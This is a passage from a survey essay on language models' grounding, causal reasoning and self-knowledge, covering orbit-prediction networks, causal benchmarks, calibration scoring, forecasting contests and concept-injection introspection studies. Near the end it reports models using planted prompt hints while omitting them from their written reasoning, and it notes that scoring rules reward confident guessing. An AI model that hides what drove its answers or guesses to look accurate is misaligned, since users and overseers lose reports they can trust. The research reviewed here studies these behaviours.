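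Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière instead explain a state's meaning by its function. A frog has a neural state that usually occurs when a fly passes but sometimes when a bee does. On theories of this kind, the state means "fly" because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so it is wrong when a bee causes it. If it meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Predicting the next token seems to give a model's internal states only the function of tracking text. But Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences favours states that help produce factually accurate answers, which gives those states the function of tracking the world.

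But this training rewards accuracy only where people can recognise it, so it might favour states that track what seems accurate to them, which would be uncomfortably close to epistemia. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids this problem, but mainly for subjects such as mathematics and code. So on this account, grounding comes in degrees and depends on the subject. One state in a model might have the function of tracking whether a program works, while another, about a politician's character, might track only what people like to read.

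### What images, tools and feedback change

Many current models also process images, so the claim that they start from text alone no longer applies to them. Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding, which in their view depends on whether training selects internal states for representing the world. The behaviour of models with vision fits their view that images are not sufficient. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such models struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study that found many of the same problems.

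Tools give models another kind of contact with the world. An agent that deletes a file can no longer open it, so the word "delete" has a consequence that the octopus never encountered. But most of this feedback reaches the model as text in its context, and it changes the weights only if developers train the model further on records of the agent's actions. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that tests whether acting in an environment improves a model's internal representations.

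A system can also keep its world model outside the network. Murphy had a language model translate a game's rules and some examples of play into a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes the result of each one. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to plan moves. Unlike a pattern of activity inside a network, the program always gives the same answer for the same position, and anyone can inspect it or test it against real games. The plans depend on an accurate translation, though. If the program leaves out a rule, the search can plan moves that the real game forbids.

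## Planetary orbits and questions about cause and effect

The program in Murphy's experiment could compute the result of any legal move, including moves nobody had played. Doing the same for events outside a game takes a causal model, an account of what causes what. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people reason with causal models and that language models have none, a difference called the causality fault. They argue that a language model follows correlations in text, so it should do badly on causes it has not read about and on situations that never happened. They call the gap between people and models at this stage "irreconcilable".

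### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what to expect after observing something. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone acted. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

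| Illness | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Taking the drug is associated with a lower recovery rate, so someone who only wants to predict recovery from the records should expect patients who took it to recover less often. Within each severity group, however, the recovery rate is 10 points higher among patients who took the drug. Severity is a common cause of treatment and recovery, since it makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug and patients less likely to recover.

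To find the effect of giving the drug, we weight the recovery rates for severe and mild cases by each group's share of all patients. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and without the drug it is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. Giving everyone the drug would therefore raise recovery by 10 points, although recovery in the records is 14 points lower among patients who took it. The calculation assumes that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, which we can't verify from the table.

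Would a particular severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it? If the drug never prevents a recovery, 40 of every 50 such patients would have, so the probability is 80%. If it helps some people and harms others, the probability could be anything from 0 to 80%. Even a perfect trial could not settle this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

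### A network that predicts orbits

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of force that also applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits takes the same step. (Some of them had also worked on the taxi-map study.)

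A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, learned to predict the positions of planets accurately. Its squared error on the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. For predictions 100 steps ahead, its squared error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the rule's.

They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already organised its predictions around masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the rest poorly.

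In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues searched for a short formula that would reproduce the network's outputs. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. They then ran the same search on the predictions of a simple statistical method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities. This search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that a system could pass the test.

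The researchers conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law of gravity. Othello networks behaved similarly when the researchers trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which were all their original training had rewarded.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how positions were encoded for the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and an inverse-square force can't be computed without accurate distances.

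Liu and colleagues instead fed in positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

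Two positions are what Newton's laws require. They fix where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, and the next position is then approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. A network that has only two positions must work out the acceleration, while one that has 100 can continue the curve. Continuing the curve also gave more accurate predictions, so training for prediction had no reason to favour Newton's solution over Kepler's.

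The difference would matter after an intervention, such as knocking the planet off course. An ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would then be wrong, while the force at its new position would still give the next step. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would perform better on unfamiliar cases. But they simulated only one planet around a star of fixed mass, and their probes show that the force can be read from the network without showing that the network uses it.

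These networks are poor proxies for large language models, which are trained on many textbook explanations of Newton's law and can write programs that simulate orbits. But the networks still show that excellent prediction does not prove a system has a causal model, so accurate text does not prove that a language model has one. A language model may also be able to state a law but fail to use it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. Yet one known force is enough to calculate the rest, because the masses within a solar system don't change and so the force times r², the square of the planet's distance from its star, is constant. In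 the paper's example, a force of 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ where r² is 728 implies one of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ where r² is 657. As when models overlook what a car wash is for, the three models surely had Newton's law of gravitation available and did not recognise that it applied.

### What current models get right

The best models of 2026 can do the hospital calculation. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on data-analysis tasks. Some involve confounding, where a common cause distorts an association, but the data allow a correction. Models passed about 95% of these on average. A system that only reported the raw correlation would get them wrong.

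Other tasks use the front-door method. Suppose the hospital had no record of severity, but nurses had measured the level of an enzyme that severity does not affect, and the drug worked only by raising that level. An analyst could then estimate the drug's effect on the enzyme and the enzyme's effect on recovery, and combine the two. On the 30 front-door tasks in the harder of two sets, the average pass rate was 40.8%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3%. A typical mistake was to say that the question could not be answered from the data when it could. One would not expect such excessive caution from a system that takes any correlation for a cause.

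Models are less reliable when they have to find the mechanism themselves. *ReplaySCM* (2026) gives them the results of interventions on an unknown system and asks for rules that a computer can run. For about 60% of problems in two of the settings, GPT-5.4 found rules that fitted every example. Only 50% of those rules in one setting and 68% in the other also got every new case right. As with the orbit network, rules can fit everything observed and still be wrong. This is sometimes unavoidable because several rules fit the same examples.

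Open-ended "what if" questions are also hard for language models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), but were still far from perfect. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, perhaps because their mechanisms are more stable and more fully described in text.

### Causal parrots and CLadder

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models cannot be causal even when they answer causal questions correctly. Text often states causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. A model that has learned which of these statements go together can recite the right one without working anything out.

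This complaint differs from the causality fault. A causal parrot repeats causal knowledge that other people established, rather than mistaking correlations between events for causes. It should therefore do well on familiar drugs and fail on a new one.

CLadder, a test from the same year, was meant to prevent models from reciting answers by generating questions that none of them could have read. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each question comes from a diagram of causes and effects and concerns one of Pearl's three levels. A program calculates the yes-or-no answer, and a template turns the whole thing into English.

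Scores on CLadder have risen a lot. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions, on which GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 71.0% and GPT-5.5 94.7% when it reasoned before answering. They argue that these scores show very little. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, reached 86.8% after training on features such as question length and whether the first probability in the question is larger than the second. Comparing two numbers is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an action. CLadder questions have also spread widely online, so models could have learned such patterns in training.

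Clarke and colleagues then deleted the parts of the questions that describe the causal diagram and the background conditions. Five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they also deleted the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

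The experiments show that a high score on CLadder is not good evidence of causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the models do no causal reasoning. If comparing two numbers usually gives the right answer, a competent statistician without the diagram would also guess well. Some questions can be answered without the numbers. For example, if two independent causes share an effect, changing one cause cannot change the other. GPT-5.5 also scored 13 points lower when it answered without reasoning first, which suggests that it was doing some calculation.

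Clarke and colleagues also tested models on *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. All the OpenAI models they tested scored between 48.6 and 52.2%, while the random forest got 79.1%. They take this as a sign that skill on CLadder does not transfer. But it would be odd if GPT-5.6 with reasoning were no better than GPT-3.5 at questions a random forest can mostly answer. The researchers asked for one-word answers, and a model that answered "no" every time would also score about 50%. Knowing how often each model answered "yes" would help explain the result.

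### The drop on fresh news

Quattrociocchi and colleagues support the causality fault by citing a substantial drop in models' performance on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. Their sources are "Causal Parrots", CLadder and *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Unveiling Causal Reasoning* tested four models on questions about BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the models' training data ended. Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA, a set of causal questions from 2011 or earlier, but 75.8% on an easier set of questions about the new articles and 69.2% on a harder one. Llama 2 fell from 75.2% to 61.6% and 56.5%. Chi and colleagues conclude that models retrieve causal knowledge from training and can derive little new knowledge.

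This comparison is also confounded, because the old and new questions differ in more than age. GPT-3.5 wrote the new ones, and for the harder set it invented false causes and effects as wrong answers. Age also doesn't explain the scores on two other sets. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, yet three of the four models did better on it, with Claude 3 Opus scoring 93.3% on CausalNet and 86.1% on e-CARE. Chi and colleagues suggest that CausalNet, which ChatGPT generated, may resemble text the models had already seen, but a difference in difficulty could explain the scores just as well. Questions written in the same way as the new ones, but about articles from 2015, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

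### The same questions put to people

People are not ideal causal reasoners either. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 kinds of question about two independent causes of one effect. The stories concerned the weather, the economy or society. They gave no probabilities, so no question had a single correct numerical answer, but good reasoning should still produce certain patterns in the answers.

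One pattern is "explaining away". If a lawn is wet, finding out that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. Dettki and colleagues describe such judgements with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time with a strength of 0.8, and b is 0.1. Given a wet lawn, the probability of rain is 89% if the sprinkler was off and 54% if it was on, a difference of 35 points. The students' estimates differed by only about 10 points. Most models showed a much larger difference. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other, although the stories made them independent, and most models did not.

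On these questions, then, people look more like the associative reasoners that the causality fault describes. But the comparison is a little unfair to them, because someone who suspects that many other things could have wet the lawn should show little explaining away. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probabilities of rain become 64% and 52%, and the difference shrinks to 12 points. The students' answers did fit a larger role for unmentioned causes, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. In a real hospital, where there is nearly always another possible cause, allowing for unmentioned causes may be safer, but it does not justify treating independent causes as related.

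Dettki and colleagues also replaced the causes and effects with random strings of letters and digits, and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. These changes affected smaller models more, though reasoning step by step often helped. Recitation can't explain this, since no text describes what a random string causes. However, the prompt specified which string caused which, so the result shows that a language model can reason from a causal model it is given, but not that it can construct one.

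The pattern also differs between models. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 showed at least some explaining away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed none. All four learned by predicting the next token, so that training method alone cannot determine whether a model reasons this way.

### Experiments in text and experiments through tools

A system that only read the hospital's records would learn that patients who got the drug recovered less often. But text also includes reports of experiments. If doctors assign the drug by tossing a coin, severity no longer affects who gets it, and they will report that about 70% recovered with the drug and 60% without. A model that learns to predict such reports learns the effect of giving the drug without running an experiment itself. Doctors also explain in these reports why they tossed a coin, and the model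 could apply that method to other questions.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents can learn strategies for experimenting from passive data and use them later, when they can act. Explanations in the training data helped. The study used simplified environments and does not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning. It predicts that models will develop more robust strategies with further training in which they act.

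Tools let a model use such strategies. An agent can change one variable, observe the result and choose its next experiment accordingly, which at least outwardly is what testing a belief involves. *CausaLab* (2026) provides a setting for such experiments, with a new hidden causal system in every run, so a model cannot succeed by reciting what it has read.

So far, agents are not very good at choosing experiments. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), they had a limited number of interventions to find out which variables affect which. The best language model scored 31.7% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 23.6% for a random baseline and 42.7% for an established statistical algorithm. The language models predicted too many causal links, while the algorithm predicted too few. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and Shen, 2026) attributes 94.5% of agents' mistakes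 to the design of their experiments and the rest to the conclusions they drew. These agents' weakness therefore lies mostly in deciding what to find out, whereas the causality fault places it in inference.

Adults have a related weakness when they can only watch. In one task, a machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Adults tend to assume that any one of the right objects is enough, and often miss rules that require two together, which preschool children infer more readily. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews research that found the adults' bias in language-model agents too. But *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that adults who could choose their own tests in a similar task did well on the two-object rules and needed relatively few tests.

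## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Choosing a good experiment depends on recognising which questions one cannot yet answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models cannot do this, and they call this difference from people the metacognitive fault. In their account, a model, unlike a person, has no internal monitor of its uncertainty or errors, and it cannot suspend judgement because it must always produce an output. When a model writes "I'm not sure", they regard the phrase as more generated text that reflects no internal signal of confidence.

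The point about output proves little if taken literally, because a person who says "I don't know" has also produced an output. The more interesting claim is that a model's "I don't know" is unrelated to whether it lacks the answer.

That claim combines several abilities that a model may not have together. A model might have an internal signal of how reliable its answer is, but the signal may not affect whether it answers. Or the signal might affect whether it answers, but the model might still report it inaccurately when someone asks how sure it is.

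### Confidence in a model's probabilities

The probabilities a model computes are the obvious place to look for a signal of what it does not know. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which van Duijn and colleagues summarise. Models gave well-calibrated scores to the options in multiple-choice questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers scored at 70% were right. The models were also fairly good at judging whether their own answers were correct. After further training, they could predict whether they knew an answer before they saw any options.

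The probability a model assigns to its answer is easier to interpret in multiple choice, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, a model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so a low probability for either can reflect uncertainty only about wording.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compute

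ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The first group is off by 10 points and the second is exactly right, so the error is 0.05.

A model could score perfectly on this measure even if its confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong. If it gets 70% of questions right and always states 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as the expected score for confidence assigned at random.

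Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model cannot track the reliability of its own representations, but a probability that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong does track it, whether or not it should be called a "monitor". This holds even if, as they could reply, these are the same next-token probabilities their account starts from and no separate part of the model inspects them.

Later training can damage this signal. Van Duijn and colleagues report that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because reward models score confident answers higher. Models are also mostly overconfident when they have to state their confidence in words. Since stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things, a model's overconfident prose is weak evidence that it lacks a better internal signal.

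### A refusal that familiar names switch off

The 2025 Anthropic study that found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model declines a question. Features inside the model that favour declining are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, which lets the model answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it does not know when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known name during the question about Batkin, the model made up an answer.

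This experiment is good evidence that the model used a signal about its own knowledge, because changing the signal changed whether it declined to answer. It also suggests how some hallucinations arise. If the model recognises a researcher's name but has no information about their papers, recognising the name may suppress the refusal and lead it to make up a title.

On this explanation, the monitor exists but relies on a crude cue. Psychologists have found the same weakness in people, whose sense of what they will remember can come from mere familiarity, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out. But the tracing covered one small model and a narrow kind of question, and a model may have no comparable cue for a faulty step in a long argument.

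### Declining a question and declining a task

Current models sometimes withhold answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested 14 of them and scored more than 600 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone as abstentions. In the film experiments, people nearly stopped saying "I don't know" once they had AI advice, so it is hard to treat abstention as a dependable human trait that machines lack.

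The confidence values that models gave when they abstained were much less orderly. Models were instructed to report a confidence of 0 when they gave no factual answer, but the share of abstentions with exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models, with a median of 35.6%. Eleven models mostly used 1 instead, as a kind of flag. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave values around 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly express confidence that abstaining was the right decision. A reader who took 0.95 as confidence in an answer would be badly misled, even though the model had sensibly abstained.

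For an agent, the comparable skill is recognising that a task cannot be done. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asked agents for the probability that a task was feasible, without letting the reply affect what they did next. On 32 feasible and 32 blocked retail tasks, the initial system had an AUROC of 0.63, so it had some ability to tell the two kinds apart. Its Brier score was 0.318. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The system's probabilities were overconfident or misplaced enough to do worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

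Changing the harness, the code around the model, raised the AUROC to 0.86 and improved the Brier score to 0.227. So how well a system reports its limits depends partly on that code. But better estimates of feasibility did not by themselves predict more useful work on the feasible tasks.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found a sharper gap between judgement and action. It studied questions that are unanswerable because the outcome depends on chance, like the next toss of a fair coin, rather than because the model missed a fact. Fabricated evidence led agents to commit to answers anyway. Adding a single instruction largely brought their actions back in line with their judgement, which people trying to overcome the same illusion rarely manage. The instruction could not have done this if the agents had no usable judgement about what was unknowable.

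The same work describes another 2026 study, in which researchers used models' internal activity to predict whether a task required a tool. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, well above that of the models' written reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that models often fail to use the monitoring signals they have. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are therefore closer to the truth about control than about monitoring.

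### Why models guess

Some of this failure comes from what developers reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to pretraining and partly to the tests that models face later.

Their argument about pretraining is that writing a true sentence is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that reliably gave true statements more probability than false ones could be used to sort the two. So if the training text gives no way to tell them apart, a model trained on it cannot reliably generate only the true ones. A birthday that appears in a single document is a typical case, since nothing else in the text makes 3 March more plausible than 9 June. Spelling and grammar are different because their patterns recur in millions of sentences. The 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,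 says that one-off facts produce errors even if the training text contains no mistakes.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three dates for his birthday, all wrong. A system could use this kind of disagreement by generating several answers to the same question and declining to respond when they differed, even if it had no ability to examine its own internal workings.

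Accuracy tests discourage a model from declining to answer because they score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Training that rewards only correct answers has the same effect. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of declining.

Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs 3 points. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is

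0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of c points, answering pays only if the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 3 that is 75%.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 30, one guesses and gets 6 right, while the other abstains. On accuracy, the model that guesses scores higher, 76 to 70. With the 3-point penalty for each of its 24 wrong answers, it scores 76 − 72 = 4, while the model that abstains still scores 70. A developer who trains a model to top an accuracy leaderboard will tend to produce one that guesses.

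Abstaining can raise a model's score even if the model sometimes misjudges what it knows. Suppose a third model declines 24 of the 30 questions it can't answer, but also 7 of the 70 it could have answered. If all 6 of its remaining guesses are wrong, it scores 63 − 18 = 45, far more than the guesser, though users miss the seven correct answers it could have given.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call hallucination a structural consequence of maximising next-token probability. Kalai and colleagues argue something similar about models that have only been pretrained, at least about rare facts. This does not mean that a finished system must hallucinate. OpenAI says it can avoid doing so by abstaining. A program that answered only from a verified list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

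Avoiding false statements while still answering most questions is difficult because a model needs both a good signal of what it knows and an incentive to act on it. Developers can provide the incentive, for example by rewarding honest confidence, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The remaining errors will come from questions on which the signal is wrong.

### Forecasts of events that had not happened

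Tests of factual knowledge do not show whether a model is confident because it has seen the question before. Forecasting avoids this problem because the answer does not yet exist when the forecaster gives a probability. Brier scores, which measure the error in such forecasts, also penalize false confidence. If events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time, always forecasting 30% gives an average score of 0.21. Always forecasting 5% gives about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

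In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the contest before.

Metaculus separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year before that.

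These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models simulate confidence continuously, even when uninformed, because a bot that did so would lose badly to professionals on questions whose outcomes are uncertain. The results are weaker evidence about how the bots arrive at suitable probabilities. A forecaster can get 30% by looking up how often similar events have happened, without inspecting its own state. Combining ten forecasts also cancels some individual errors, for people and for bots, so a tie between teams does not show that each bot was well calibrated. And requesting probabilities, as the contest does, encourages a system to express doubt, while an ordinary request for an answer does not.

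### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model could forecast well and still give a made-up account of its own workings. To test such accounts, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model independently of its answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this by inserting known concepts into a Claude model's activity. To find the pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity in one layer while asking whether it detected an injected "thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

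A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then identified the concept. This order rules out cases where the model has already written about bread, for example, and infers the concept from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

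Lindsey tested whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detections to get a chance to talk about the concept, by inviting it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials.

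Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked the model just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed. The successful replies included vivid descriptions of thoughts that felt intrusive or intense, but Lindsey warns that the model may have invented these descriptions.

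In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activity and not only on the text. This task is closer to ordinary error-monitoring than reporting an injected thought is.

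### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

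The models named the injected concept correctly in at most about 14% of trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the models had access to the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it. For example, when the concept was "ocean", "sea" should have been a more common wrong answer than "apple". The models seem instead to detect that something is odd and then guess the concept.

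Some controls also gave less clear results than Lindsey's. At a setting where Qwen did well, injection led it to say in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes does not explain all of those claims, though it may explain many of them.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause inside open models. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose training stages are all available, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

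In the trained model, some features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This resembles how recognising a name in a question suppresses a model's default refusal to answer. Macar and colleagues also found that naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the many "apple" answers.

The ability may be stronger than the models' replies suggest. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens before the output. Training a model to deny having thoughts might make its claims about itself more modest but no more accurate.

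Singh and colleagues question whether the models are detecting changes in their own states or just noticing that something is unusual. In the original test, the only unusual trials were those where the model's activity had been altered, so a model could pass either way. The researchers therefore added trials that left the activity alone but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often called this an injection too. Neither model could reliably tell altered activity from a strange prompt, even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer.

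This undermines the claim that the models recognise interference with their internal states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have a monitor, since a monitor could register what is in a state without registering where it came from. But they don't count detection alone as introspection, which they say requires a representation about another representation. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded some threshold could pass many tests without such a representation. Lindsey also accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence of these representations.

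The simple rule of flagging unusual activity might be enough to correct the metacognitive fault, since a model could use the warning to avoid errors without understanding what caused it. But the experiments tested the rule on injected concepts, which are unusual. Nothing in them shows that it would also warn a model that is about to invent a birthday, because not knowing a birthday is normal for a language model.

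Models' explanations of their answers are less encouraging. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. People also confidently give reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes.

### Keeping a conclusion after judging it unjustified

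If a model can use information that its reports about itself leave out, those reports may not settle what it knows. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that examines a software library's code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A highly reliable evaluator finds no error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against one's better judgement.

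When an agent's self-assessment rejects one of its conclusions, the natural remedy is a veto, which makes the agent drop the conclusion. Consistency does not require this, since the agent could drop the warning instead. The best argument for the veto is the practical one that if most warnings are good and the agent cannot tell which are misleading, it will do better by always heeding them.

The premise is plausible for people, because someone who could tell when a warning was right would have to be sensitive to an error they had failed to notice. Agolli argues that the premise can be false for an artificial agent. The process that keeps or drops conclusions may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the process writing the self-assessment cannot use. The planted hints show that information can affect an answer without appearing in the explanation, but they do not show that such information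 is a sign of good reasoning.

Suppose an agent's self-assessment rejects 100 conclusions, of which 70 are defective and 30 are sound. A veto discards all 100. Without the veto, the agent keeps 24 of the sound conclusions and 14 of the defective ones. If a true report earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, the agent scores 10 points without the veto and 0 with it. If a false report loses 3 points, the agent scores −18 without the veto and still 0 with it. The agent tells sound conclusions from defective ones equally well in both cases, but its judgment is good enough to act on without the self-assessment only when a false report loses 1 point.

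Agolli proposes letting a negative self-assessment prompt a further check, a qualified report or a delay, without automatically deleting the conclusion. He also thinks developers should not simply reward agents when their conclusions and self-assessments agree, because an agent could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded. One objection is that an agent allowed to keep conclusions it judges unjustified might dismiss every warning by citing the conclusion in question. Answering this objection requires a record of cases in which the conclusion and the self-assessment disagreed and someone later found out which was right. A self-assessment that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong in most of those cases.

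## Moral dilemmas and whether models have values

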